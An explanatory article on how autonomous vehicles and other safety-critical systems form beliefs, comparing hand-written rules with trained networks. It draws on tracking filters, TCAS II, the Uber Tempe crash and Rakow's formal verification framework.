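# Rule-defined and learned belief formation in safety-critical autonomous systems

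## Beliefs in an autonomous system and two ways to form them

An autonomous system is a machine that pursues its goals without human intervention and adapts when its surroundings change. Examples include driverless taxis, drones, driverless trains and mobile factory robots, though their degree of autonomy varies. Many of these machines are safety-critical, meaning a fault can injure or kill someone or do serious damage. Engineers therefore specify the conditions each one is designed for, such as roads, weather and speeds, which are called its operational design domain. A taxi company might exclude snow or motorways from its taxis' domain.

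An autonomous system has no direct access to the facts around it. It has only sensor readings, information its designers built in, and very little time. Its belief is what it currently treats as possible or true about its past, present and future surroundings, and it acts on that belief. Belief formation is the function that turns the history of observations and built-in knowledge into the current belief. In *A Doxastic Characterisation of Autonomous Decisive Systems*, Astrid Rakow (2022) writes it as B = 𝓑(h, K), where h is the history of observations and K is the knowledge base. The knowledge base holds statements that the designers, or sources they trust such as a traffic control system, make the system believe. Rakow's examples include the speed limit in built-up areas and the rule that a car can rely on another's promise to give way. Drivers do break such promises, so an entry in the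 knowledge base can be false, and the system will still act on it.

### From a sensor reading to the brakes

*Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (Sifakis and Harel, 2023) divides an autonomous car's work into five functions. Perception uses camera images and other signals to identify known kinds of object, such as people and traffic lights, along with their positions and movements. Reflection combines this information into a model of the surroundings, including what each object could do next. This model is the car's belief. Goal management selects the goals that currently apply, and planning computes the braking and steering commands to meet them. Knowledge management keeps background facts up to date, such as how fast a given type of car can accelerate. For safe driving, the cycle repeats about every tenth of a second.

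A sensible decision rule for the car is to brake if any future it treats as possible contains a collision. Suppose its belief is "a pedestrian, one metre from the lane, who may cross". At a walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, she could enter the lane after 0.7 seconds and would need about two more seconds to cross it. At its present speed, the car would arrive after 2.5 seconds, when she could still be in the lane. One possible future therefore contains a collision, so the car brakes. At a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, it needs 10 metres to stop, so it can stop well before reaching her.

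Now suppose the car instead believes that the same woman, standing in the same place, is a litter bin. Litter bins don't move, so none of the car's predicted futures contains a collision, and the decision rule, correctly applied, lets the car keep its speed. If she steps out when the car is 8 metres away, the car still hits her at about 4.5 metres per second (16 km/h), even if it corrects its belief and brakes immediately. An inspector who checked only the decision rule would find no error.

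Some errors are harmless enough that an engineer may tolerate them, as when a car mistakes a giant flower pot for a litter bin, Rakow (2023) remarks in *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*. A car also doesn't need every detail of a scene. At a pedestrian crossing, it doesn't need the colour of anyone's shirt, and it needs the number of people only if it is considering a detour and has to estimate when the group will have crossed.

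A belief can also go wrong by leaving something out. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off. Federal accident investigators published the sequence of events in March, and the Santa Monica Daily Press reported it in *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*. The girl got out of the last of five queued cars and crossed quickly in front of it and behind a stopped Chevrolet Suburban. The taxi was doing 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet outside a 15 mph school zone. McGraw Hill's *Child Hit by Waymo Self-Driving Car* (2026) quotes a company statement that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and had slowed to under 6 mph when it hit her. She reported minor injuries.

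If Waymo's account is right, the car formed a correct belief about the girl as soon as she was visible. *ODI Resume* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, opened an investigation into whether the car exercised appropriate caution before that, given the school, the hour and the children nearby. In terms of belief, the question is whether the car should have treated an unseen child between the queued cars as possible before any sensor detected one. A car drives too fast if it treats too little as possible, but it never gets past a row of parked cars if it treats everything as possible. The investigators had not determined a probable cause when they published their preliminary findings.

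### Why engineers speak of beliefs

The word "belief" is normally used of minds, and philosophers have no agreed theory of it. Engineers can use functionalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes as the view that a mental state is defined by its causes and effects, whatever its inner make-up. Similarly, a hard drive is defined by what it does for a computer, whether it is made of plastic or steel. For a functionalist, a state is roughly a belief if perception typically produces it and it typically leads to action when combined with a goal. The car's "pedestrian, may cross" fits this definition because sensor readings cause it, predictions draw on it, and the brakes respond to it. *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (Ma and Valton, 2023) applies the same account to AI and gives a self-driving car's perceptual beliefs about obstacles as an example. This use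 of "belief" does not imply consciousness, and readers who dislike the word can substitute Ma and Valton's alternative, "belief-like states", with very little loss of meaning.

However, as *AI Wellbeing* (2025) points out, functionalism cannot settle whether a machine has beliefs until someone specifies the role that beliefs play, and a theorist who takes that role from human psychology may refuse to extend it to machines. For a car, the role can be narrow and practical. McCarthy (1979) argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* that ascribing beliefs is useful to engineers because people can often repair a program by diagnosing the fault as a false belief, then looking only for how the machine stores that belief and what produced it. In the litter-bin case, the engineer would examine perception and not the brakes.

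The role also separates a belief from a mere output. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026), which discusses language models, requires that a belief serve as a premise in the agent's further reasoning and guide what it does. If a car's dashboard shows the label "pedestrian" while the planner uses a different signal, the label doesn't tell us what the car is acting on. The designers of hand-written software decide which variable the planner reads, but in a trained system someone has to find out whether any internal state has this role. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) treats that question as largely empirical.

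### Automatic and autonomous

An automatic system carries out choices that people made at design time, while an autonomous system makes choices based on its beliefs. Sifakis and Harel classify thermostats and lifts as automatic because these devices pursue very simple goals through fixed control policies and need none of the five functions. Rakow's definition differs in that an automatic system may have rich beliefs, but its actions need not make sense given those beliefs.

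Her illustration is a toy car, Ego, that wants to turn across the path of an oncoming car. The turn is safe if the other car is fast, because it clears the junction before Ego gets there, but the two collide if it is slow. Ego's knowledge base links red with fast and blue with slow, which is true in the toy world. However, Ego's colour sensor has a permanent fault that swaps red and blue, and Ego trusts it. When a slow blue car approaches, Ego believes it is red and therefore fast, and turns into its path. Turning is rational given that belief, but it is the worst choice available.

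An engineer who knows about the fault might leave Ego's beliefs alone and patch its actions, so that it turns when it believes "blue" and drives straight on when it believes "red". This is absurd given Ego's belief that blue cars are the dangerous ones, but it works every time in the toy world. The automatic version beats the autonomous one because a person put the missing fact into the action rule.

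An automatic system's success depends on its engineer having foreseen the situation. When something unforeseen happens, the system may have no rule that applies, whereas an autonomous system can still predict the outcome of each action and choose the best action. How good that choice is depends on how accurate the system's beliefs and predictions are.

Whether a system is automatic or autonomous does not depend on whether people wrote its rules for forming beliefs. Ego chooses autonomously, even though its beliefs follow from a few written statements. A trained network that mapped each camera image straight to a steering angle, without first making a prediction, would arguably be closer to an automatic system in Rakow's sense.

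### Written rules and training

In rule-defined belief formation, people write explicit rules, thresholds or formulas that lead from observations to beliefs, and anyone can read, dispute and change them. For the figure at the kerb, one rule might treat any upright object between 1 and 2 metres tall as a possible pedestrian, and keep doing so for two seconds after the sensors lose it. Rakow gives a rule about time, under which a car that finds the road slippery on a cold, wet January morning should believe that it will still be slippery a millisecond later, and need not check again.

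In learned belief formation, engineers collect examples, typically images in which people have marked the pedestrians. A training procedure then adjusts the weights, which are the numbers inside a neural network, until the network's outputs match the marks. Engineers don't write a rule for each belief, so they write none about coats or litter bins. The trained network is usually opaque, meaning that people cannot readily interpret its internal states and steps even with full access to the code and weights.

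Few driverless cars run on written rules alone, because neural networks are, in Sifakis and Harel's judgement, the best technology for perception. Designs differ in how much of the remaining work they assign to trained components. End-to-end models assign the most, using a single trained network to map sensor data to driving actions or a planned path.

In a 2023 report, Rakow writes that autonomous systems that form beliefs by a set of rules still play an important role, especially in safety-critical applications, although AI systems that "intransparently build their beliefs" are gaining importance. She offers no evidence or argument for this one-sentence remark. She had no particular need to, because her subject is which observations and knowledge a system requires, and the remark introduces a definition of rule sets that she uses in a proof. The claim about engineering practice still needs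 testing.

Sifakis and Harel judge that autonomous driving is too complex for traditional engineering from explicit models, and that end-to-end learning is too hard to explain for critical uses. If they are right about explicit models, rules might still be used in safety-critical systems for some narrower purpose than forming the whole belief, or simply because regulators and engineers are used to them.

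### Readable, provable, accurate

The word "intransparently" suggests that one reason to prefer rules may be that people can read them. Two other reasons often accompany this one, that engineers can prove things about rules and that rules give more reliable beliefs. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

After a crash, an engineer wants to read in the log what the system believed at the decisive moment, such as that an object was a stationary litter bin. Many trained perception networks produce such labels, so a belief can be readable even if the steps that led to it are not. Written rules don't guarantee that people can trace those steps either, once there are thousands of rules and they interact.

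Proving that a system has the properties it should have requires a specification, an exact statement of what the system must or must not do. In Rakow's toy world, the ban on collisions is written □(xₑ = 2 ∧ yₑ = 2 ⇒ xₒ ≠ 2), which means that whenever Ego is on the junction square, the other car is not. Verification is a proof that the system, or a model of it, meets its specification in every case covered. The cases come from a design-time world, the formal model of the surroundings that engineers treat as the truth while they design and check the system. If real pedestrians do things that the model leaves out, the proof does not cover those actions.

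Engineers test a system by running it on a sample of cases, in simulation or on the road. Even a million passes don't guarantee that the system will handle the next case correctly. But a road test exposes it to real conditions, such as rain and children, including any that the design-time model of the world omits. Sifakis and Harel think simulation and testing are the only realistic way to validate an autonomous system as a whole.

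Whether the beliefs are accurate depends on how they compare with the world and on which errors count. Rakow constructs a version of Ego that is always wrong about the other car's colour and also wrong about which colour is dangerous. The two errors cancel, so Ego drives as well as it would with correct beliefs.

The Ego that turned into the slow car's path shows that a system can have some of these three properties without the others. Its beliefs are short enough to read aloud, and an engineer could prove that they never contradict its knowledge base. But they are false every time another car approaches, because a sensor swaps two colours and no rule in the system allows for that. A trained network can instead form accurate beliefs on nearly every test image without anyone being able to explain how it arrives at them.

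## How belief formation by written rules works and fails

A rule-defined system builds its belief about an object in steps. It detects something, matches the detection to an object it is already tracking, confirms or drops that object, estimates its motion, classifies it and predicts its path. In cars, trained networks now do most of the detecting and classifying, but engineers often still write the rules for the other steps.

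### From a detection to a predicted path

A detection is a sensor's indication that something was at a particular place and time. One simple written method uses lidar, a laser scanner that measures the distance to points all around the car, and treats any dense cluster of points as an object. Cellina, Corno and Savaresi (2025), in *Target Tracking via LiDAR-RADAR Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Racing*, describe a tracker that uses both these clusters and radar measurements. All its rules from matching onwards are hand-written. It ran on a driverless race car that overtook other cars at up to 275 km/h.

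The software keeps a track for each object, a running record of its estimated position and motion. In each cycle, it predicts where every tracked object should be, measures the distance from each prediction to each new detection, and rules out pairs that are too far apart. From the remaining pairs, it chooses the matching with the smallest total distance. Using the total matters when objects are close together. Suppose two pedestrians walk in single file, the car expects them at 0 and 1 metres along the pavement, and new detections appear at 0.9 and 1.8 metres. Matching the closest pair first would link the front pedestrian to the detection at 0.9 metres and leave the rear one with a jump of 1.8 metres. Minimising the total distance moves both forward by a little under a metre, which is more plausible.

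A detection that fits no existing track starts a new track, which the car doesn't act on yet. On the race car, a track goes from "tentative" to "accepted" to "confirmed" as detections accumulate, and only confirmed tracks reach the rest of the software. *SWTrack* (2024) instead starts a track after two sightings and deletes it after four frames without one. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes a tracker for Waymo's public driving data. The tracker gives each track a score between 0 and 3, adding the detector's confidence for each match and subtracting 0.3 for each miss, so a track with the top score reaches zero after ten misses in a row.

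A classifier with written rules might label anything narrow, upright and slower than 10 km/h a pedestrian. It would then mislabel a cyclist waiting at a traffic light, and errors like this help explain why engineers prefer trained networks for this step. The simplest rule for predicting an object's path is that it keeps its present speed and direction. The race-car tracker adds knowledge of the circuit to predict that an opponent will turn as the track curves. This is reasonable for a car near the limit of its grip, which can do little else, but wrong for a car that has just spun.

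Such rules can work very well. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *3D Multi-Object Tracking*, attached a hand-written tracker to a ready-made trained detector. It tracked cars more accurately than two rival systems that also used neural networks for tracking, and it processed 207 frames a second without a graphics processor. *Foundation4D* (2026) still uses this approach, joining a new network's detections into tracks with written matching rules and a constant-speed motion model. However, it works on recordings, so it can correct earlier estimates using later observations that a car on the road would not yet have.

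### A belief written as a probability distribution

Sensors are noisy, so a good belief about position includes how uncertain the position is. A Bayes filter is a written rule for updating such a belief:

bel(xₜ) = η · p(zₜ | xₜ) · ∫ p(xₜ | xₜ₋₁) · bel(xₜ₋₁) dxₜ₋₁

Here xₜ is the state at time t, such as a pedestrian's position and speed, and zₜ is the new sensor reading. The integral is the prediction, which shifts and spreads the old belief according to how pedestrians walk. The term p(zₜ | xₜ) then gives more weight to states that would make the new reading likely, and η rescales the result so the probabilities add up to 1. In Rakow's notation, the motion and sensor models belong to the knowledge base K, while the history h enters only through the previous belief.

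Suppose a car starts with a 1% probability that a pedestrian is standing at a dark kerb. Its detector fires with probability 0.9 if she is there and 0.01 if she isn't. After one detection, the probability that she is there is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0099), or about 48%. After a second detection, it is about 99%.

The Kalman filter is the version for motion and sensor models that are linear and errors that follow a normal distribution. Leaving out known control inputs, Welch and Bishop (2004), in *An Introduction to the Kalman Filter*, write the model as

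xₖ = A xₖ₋₁ + wₖ₋₁  and  zₖ = H xₖ + vₖ

where A describes how the state changes from one step to the next, H describes what the sensor measures, and w and v are random errors with covariances Q and R. The belief consists of an estimate x̂ and its covariance P. In each cycle, the filter first predicts:

x̂⁻ = A x̂  and  P⁻ = A P Aᵀ + Q

It then corrects the prediction with the measurement:

K = P⁻Hᵀ (H P⁻Hᵀ + R)⁻¹,  x̂ = x̂⁻ + K (z − H x̂⁻),  P = (I − K H) P⁻

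The gain K (unrelated to the knowledge base) sets how far the measurement moves the estimate. If the car predicts a pedestrian at 10 metres with a variance of 1, and a sensor with a variance of 0.5 measures her at 10.6 metres, the gain is 1 / (1 + 0.5), or two thirds. The new estimate is 10.4 metres, with a variance of 0.33. The filter doesn't need to store old readings. *The Discrete Kalman Filter* explains that each estimate takes all past measurements into account through the previous estimate.

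The formula for P doesn't contain the measurement z, so if the sensor had put the pedestrian at 20 metres, in clear disagreement with the prediction, the estimate would have jumped to 16.7 metres with the same variance of 0.33. The stated confidence comes from Q and R, which people choose. *Probabilistic 3D Multi-Object Tracking for Autonomous Driving* (2020) points out that Weng's tracker used identity matrices multiplied by a rule-of-thumb number, which gives position, heading and size the same uncertainty even though they have different units. Engineers usually exclude wild readings with the distance limit in the matching step, but the rejected reading then starts a second track, and the car may come to believe there are two pedestrians.

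### Three detections in five frames

Many trackers confirm an object once they have detected it in at least M of the last N scans. Radar engineers call this an M-of-N rule. *Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cognitive Radar Resource Management* (2026) treats it as the standard model and uses three detections in four scans. Similarly, a car might believe an object is there after at least three detections in five frames. The software has to store detection results from only a few recent frames, so the rule can be written as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states.

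If the detector finds a real object in each frame with probability 0.9, independently of the other frames, the chance that the object passes within five frames is

10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.991

If the detector raises a false alarm at an empty spot with probability 0.01 per frame, the same formula gives a probability of about 0.00001 that the rule accepts a phantom. At 10 frames a second, a car that believed every detection would register about 360 phantoms an hour at that one spot, compared with about one every five hours under the 3-of-5 rule.

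Requiring three detections delays confirmation. The third detection comes at least 0.2 seconds after the first, and a car travelling at 15 metres per second covers 3 metres in that time. If the detector misses two frames in between, the delay is 0.4 seconds and the car covers 6 metres. *A Computationally Efficient Likelihood Approximation for Target Tracking in Time-Varying Multipath Channels* (2026) evaluates a confirmation rule by the chance of confirming a real target, the chance of confirming a phantom, and the mean time to confirmation. It averages the time only over the runs in which confirmation happened, so a tracker that never confirms difficult targets can still have a short average delay.

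The figures 0.991 and 0.00001 are correct only if the frames are independent, which they rarely are. Whatever hides a pedestrian in one frame, such as a dark coat or a low sun, is usually still there a tenth of a second later. In an extreme case, the detector might find 90% of pedestrians in every frame and the other 10% in none. Its average detection rate is still 0.9, but the rule now misses one pedestrian in ten instead of one in 117. False alarms repeat too. If each one has a 50% chance of recurring in the next frame, the probability of three in a row is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0025, about 250 times the earlier figure.

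Weng and colleagues used recorded drives to test how the number of required matches affects a tracker's errors. When the tracker accepted a car after one match, it reported 797 false cars and missed 693 real ones, counted frame by frame. Requiring three matches cut the false cars to 365 and raised the missed ones to 788. With five, there were 278 false cars and 988 missed ones. If false alarms were rare and independent, requiring three matches should have removed nearly all of them, but more than 40% remained. Some of these probably had other causes, such as badly placed boxes, but the result is consistent with a detector that repeats its mistakes.

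### TCAS II

Since 1990, airliners have carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II), a rule-defined system for forming beliefs about nearby traffic. It is the last resort when air traffic control has failed to keep two aircraft apart. In a 2011 booklet, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that about 25,000 units were operating worldwide.

TCAS II sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft. The replies give it each aircraft's distance and bearing and usually its altitude, and successive replies show how fast the aircraft is approaching. The software then estimates the time until the two are closest, called tau:

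range tau (seconds) = 3600 × distance (nautical miles) ÷ closing speed (knots)

A second tau estimates the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude. Both taus must fall below a threshold before the system issues an alert, and the thresholds depend on altitude. Between 5,000 and 10,000 feet, a tau of 40 seconds triggers a traffic advisory, which helps the pilots look for the other aircraft. A tau of 25 seconds triggers a resolution advisory, which tells them to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. For two aircraft closing at 600 knots, these times correspond to 6.7 and 4.2 nautical miles. In slides from 2024, the FAA tells pilots not to manoeuvre in response to a traffic advisory.

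The software chooses between a climb and a descent by projecting both, assuming that the pilots react within five seconds and reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. It normally picks the direction that gives more separation, but avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if it can. If both aircraft have TCAS II, the two units coordinate by data link so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends.

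The basic tau rule alerts too late when aircraft close slowly. Two aircraft flying almost side by side and closing at 20 knots do not reach a tau of 25 seconds until they are 0.14 nautical miles (about 260 metres) apart. The designers therefore added a minimum distance, 0.55 nautical miles in this altitude band, within which the range test is met however slowly the aircraft are closing. They added a similar limit for altitude. The distance limit is smaller near the ground, but it still causes needless alerts when aircraft approach parallel runways that are closer together than the limit.

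A more serious flaw emerged in service. When two aircraft at similar altitudes both climb or both descend, and only one crew is following its advisory, that crew may need the opposite instruction. Version 7.0 did not always give it. In July 2002, two aircraft collided at Überlingen in Germany, and the FAA lists a crew following the controller's instructions instead of the advisory as a contributing factor. Version 7.1, whose standard dates from June 2008, added a rule for reversing advisories in this situation. The designers also replaced the spoken advisory "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off". The old advisory always meant to climb or descend more slowly, but some pilots had done the reverse.

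Even so, the FAA estimates from its safety studies that TCAS II reduces the number of near mid-air collisions by more than 90%, after counting those it causes. Much of this success depends on a narrow task and cooperative aircraft. Other aircraft transmit the information TCAS II needs, so it doesn't have to recognise anything in an image, but it has no belief about an aircraft without a working transponder. Its planned successor, ACAS X, replaces much of the hand-written logic with computer-optimised tables.

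### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph, with an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the car's beliefs from its logs.

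| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
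| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before it hit her, when she was about 350 feet away, and tracked her until impact, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. Its prediction rules made this error much worse. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software ignored all the object's earlier positions when predicting its path, so each change discarded the evidence that she was walking across the road. The software expected an object classed as "other" to stay where it was, because that class had no assumed goal. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow that lane.

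The NTSB calculated from braking tests that the car could have stopped before reaching her if it had begun full braking no later than about two seconds before impact, 3.5 seconds after the first detection. Half a second before that deadline, the car believed that a bicycle was travelling along the next lane.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around an object partly in its lane. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency. It then held back braking for one second because Uber's engineers were worried about false alarms and wanted to give the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over. The pause worked much like a confirmation rule, except that it lasted a full second and came after the car had tracked the object for more than four seconds. When the pause ended, the car sounded an alarm and planned only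 a gentle slowdown, because it was designed not to brake at full force when braking could no longer prevent a collision. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, with the car travelling at 39 mph.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator looking at her phone instead of the road. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system drove, partly because the two sets of radars could interfere. In Volvo's simulations of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

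The unstable classifications probably came from trained networks. In *Inside a Self-driving Uber*, Uber engineer Ranney describes the company's perception software as "mostly learned models" and its prediction software as a mixture of hand-coded algorithms and learned models. He was speaking about the system in general, however, and the NTSB doesn't say which parts of this car's software were learned. Design rules made the system discard the track history, treat "other" objects as stationary and delay braking. The changing classifications alone need not have prevented the car from predicting the pedestrian's path.

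The software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing a road away from a marked crossing, and the role of this omission is harder to determine. The software could still predict such a crossing from the measured speed of someone it consistently classified as a pedestrian. The omission could have affected her predicted path only if the car had first recognised her as a pedestrian. Yet the NTSB also cites it as a reason why the car never recognised her as one, without explaining the connection.

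### Readable rules that are wrong

People at Uber knew that pedestrians cross between junctions. The company's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators told investigators that they occasionally met such pedestrians, and Uber's training prepared operators for them. But nobody had written a crossing goal for such pedestrians into the software. A rule-defined system can therefore fail to cover a familiar case if nobody thought to include it in the rules.

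Rules that look sensible alone can also fail in combination. One rule might confirm an object after three detections in five frames. Another might restart tracking when the object's class changes, since a bicycle moves differently from a parked car. But if restarting also resets the detection count, the car never confirms an object whose class changes every second frame, even if it detects the object in every frame.

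The limits on the Uber car's braking interacted in a similar way. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, but could increase its braking by only 5 metres per second squared each second. Reaching full braking would have taken 1.4 seconds, and the software detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, so the car could not have reached full braking in time even without the one-second pause.

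Thresholds are brittle because a small change in a number, or in the data, can change the belief completely. Weng's tracker matches a predicted car to a detected one if their boxes overlap by at least 1%. Raising this minimum to 25% increased the number of missed cars from 788 to 1,322. For pedestrians, the tracker used a maximum distance of 1 metre on one set of recordings and 10 metres on another. When its own aircraft is flying low, TCAS II treats an aircraft with an older type of transponder as being on the ground if its altitude is less than 360 feet above the estimated ground level. It would therefore suppress alerts about a helicopter with such a transponder hovering at 350 feet.

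A rule that fixes one error can introduce another. The detector in Weng and colleagues' tracker sometimes reported a car as facing backwards, and averaging this with the tracked heading could leave the car pointing sideways. They therefore added a rule that turns the tracked heading around by 180 degrees if it differs from the detected one by more than 90. The rule made tracking more accurate and reduced the number of broken tracks from 50 to 15. But if the detected heading is the wrong one, the rule turns a correct track backwards. This error doesn't change the accuracy score, because a box takes up the same space whichever end is the front.

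All of these rules are short enough to read, and anyone who asked the right question could have found the faults. Their readability did help with the repairs after the Tempe crash. Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and to brake in an emergency without the one-second pause, even when braking can only reduce the force of an impact. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, a car running software from September 2018 started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman. But that version also classified her correctly as a pedestrian from 88 metres away, so the simulation doesn't show whether the new rules would have saved her if the car had kept misclassifying her.

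## What can be proved about rule-defined beliefs

Uber's prediction rules were readable, but they failed for a woman crossing the road away from a junction. Engineers would prefer to find such a fault before a car drives, by trying to prove that its rules give it good enough beliefs for its goals. Rakow set out a mathematical framework for such proofs in 2022 and extended it in 2023. For one kind of rule set, an algorithm can always determine whether the rules meet this standard, if engineers first supply a complete model of the surroundings.

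### A world of two cars

In this framework, the design-time world is a graph. Each node is a state of the whole scene, and each edge leads from a state to one that can come next. Rakow writes the graph as W = (S, Ed, L, I), where S is the set of states, Ed the set of edges, L the labels and I the set of initial states. Each state is labelled with the facts that hold in it, and each edge with a pair of actions, one by the system and one by its surroundings, because both act at the same time.

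Her toy car, Ego, drives along the bottom row of a small grid, starting in column 1. The other car starts in column 4 of the row above and drives towards it. In each step, Ego moves one square forward or, in column 2 only, turns into the other car's row. Slow cars are blue and move one square per step. Fast cars are red and move two squares in their first step and one in each later step. Ego's distance sensor is broken, so it has to infer from the other car's colour whether it is slow or fast. Ego's colour sensor is correct when the cars are less than two squares apart, but swaps red and blue at two squares or more.

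| | Other car is slow and blue | Other car is fast and red |
|---|---|---|
| Start: Ego in column 1 | Other in column 4, sensor reads red | Other in column 4, sensor reads blue |
| After one step: Ego in column 2 | Other in column 3, sensor reads blue | Other in column 2, sensor reads red |
| After two steps, if Ego turns | Other in column 2: collision | Other in column 1: no collision |

Ego should therefore turn only if the other car is fast. (The prose of a later example in the 2022 paper swaps "fast" and "slow", but the formulas beside it agree with this rule.)

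Engineers write Ego's goals in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as □ ("always") and ◇ ("eventually") to ordinary logic. The most important goal is the ban on collisions given earlier, followed by ◇(yₑ = 3), which means that Ego eventually reaches the third row, completing the turn. A strategy achieves the list up to a given priority if it meets every goal of that priority or higher, whatever the surroundings do.

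### From beliefs to decisions

A belief is a set of worlds that Ego considers possible, with marks on the states it might be in now. The paths leading to a marked state are Ego's believed past, and the paths leading out of it are the futures Ego expects. These worlds can differ from the design-time world. For example, Ego might consider a road six squares long with the junction in column 3. However, the designers must fix a finite set of possible beliefs in advance.

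The knowledge base restricts the choice among them. Ego's contains the statements that it starts in column 1, that it can turn only in column 2, that red cars are fast and blue ones slow, and that a car never changes type. Rakow calls a belief formation *knowledge-consistent* if every belief it produces satisfies the current knowledge base:

𝓑(h, K) ⊨ K for every observation history h

where ⊨ means "satisfies".

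This condition applies to each belief separately. When a slow car approaches, Ego first reads red and believes that the car is fast. One step later it reads blue and believes that the car is slow. Neither belief contains a car that changes type, so both satisfy the knowledge base, even though Ego's belief about the car's type has changed. In the Tempe crash, the classifications alternated between "vehicle" and "other", but each could likewise have satisfied a rule that objects never change class. In her 2023 report, Rakow sketches a logic that covers whole sequences of beliefs and could forbid such switching, but she leaves its study to later work.

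To choose an action, Ego simulates its options in the worlds it considers possible. A belief justifies an action if a best strategy for those worlds prescribes that action in every state Ego might currently be in. Suppose Ego needs a filling station and believes one is nearby, either to the left or to the right. The best strategy is to turn left in one possible world and right in the other, so the belief justifies neither turn. An engineer would then have to improve Ego's information or add a goal such as choosing the safe option when uncertain.

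A system is *autonomous-decisive* under the 2022 definition if it always takes justified actions and no strategy with the same observations would achieve more of the goal list in the design-time world. The 2023 report adds an *optimal* version, which requires the system to do as well as a strategy with access to every fact. A car with poor sensors could meet the 2022 standard by using them as well as possible, but fail the 2023 standard because of what they miss.

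### Rules as finite automata

The proof about rule sets applies to *regular* belief formation, in which a finite list of patterns determines the belief. Each belief Bᵢ has a pattern, written as a regular expression ρᵢ, and the system holds Bᵢ exactly when its observation history fits ρᵢ. Two patterns are enough for the two-car world, leaving aside Ego's own position. A history that ends with a red reading produces the belief that the other car is fast, and one that ends with a blue reading produces the belief that it is slow.

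Regular expressions describe exactly the patterns that finite automata can recognise. One example is the tracking rule that confirms an object after three detections in five frames. If 1 stands for a detection and 0 for a miss, and any frames before the start count as misses, the automaton has 32 states, one for each pattern of the last five frames. With each new frame, it drops the oldest digit and adds the new one at the end, so a detection moves it from 00101 to 01011. The car believes an object is there in the 16 states with at least three 1s. The matching regular expression covers every history that ends in one of those 16 patterns. Some states, such as 00000 and 11000, always lead to the same beliefs whatever frames follow, and merging such states reduces the 32 to 20.

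With so few states, an engineer can prove a property by checking every one. From any state, three detections in a row lead to a pattern ending in 111, so the car will always believe the object is there. The same check shows that if the detector finds the object only in every second frame, the automaton alternates between 10101, with three detections, and 01010, with two, and the car's belief changes with every frame. An engineer could fix this by requiring fewer detections to keep an object than to confirm it.

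Some simple rules are not regular, meaning that no finite-state machine can implement them. For example, a car that believes an object is present whenever detections so far outnumber misses has to keep a count that can grow without limit.

### Checking a rule set

For a regular belief formation, Rakow proves that an algorithm can decide whether the beliefs preserve everything in the design-time world that the goals require. Every strategy that the beliefs justify must achieve as much of the goal list as an ideal driver who knows all the facts. The algorithm works as follows:

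1. It finds the most that the ideal driver can guarantee. It looks for a strategy that achieves the complete goal list and, if there is none, drops the least important goal and tries again.
2. For each possible belief, it computes the actions that the belief justifies.
3. It builds an automaton that reads Ego's observations and outputs the actions justified by the resulting belief. This is possible because the belief formation is regular.
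4. It combines this automaton with the design-time world. Ego can now take only justified actions, while the surroundings can still do anything the model allows. The algorithm then checks whether every path through the combined graph meets the goals that the ideal driver can guarantee.

In the two-car world, the last step is short enough to do by hand. If the other car is slow, Ego reads red and then blue. Its first belief is false but harmless, because it can only drive forward in column 1. By the time it can turn, it correctly believes the car is slow, so it drives straight. If the other car is fast, Ego reads blue and then red, and turns safely. Neither path contains a collision, so the rules pass.

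When the colours are permanently swapped, as described earlier, Ego turns into the path of a slow car, so the rules fail. The sequence of states that leads to the collision shows the engineer why. Patching Ego's actions would still work in both cases, because its belief history contains enough information. Under Rakow's definitions, the patched car does as well as any driver could, but it isn't autonomous-decisive because its beliefs don't justify its actions.

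### Constructing a belief formation

A related theorem covers systems that do not yet have belief-formation rules. The engineer supplies the design-time world, goals, observations, possible beliefs and knowledge base. An algorithm either constructs a knowledge-consistent belief formation that makes the system autonomous-decisive or establishes that none exists.

The proof turns the choice of beliefs into a game. The algorithm copies the design-time world and replaces each of Ego's actions with the beliefs that would justify it and satisfy the knowledge base. If no such beliefs exist, the algorithm blocks the action. It then searches for a successful strategy that uses only what Ego can observe. Because the moves in this game are beliefs, the strategy assigns a belief to every observation history and is therefore a belief formation.

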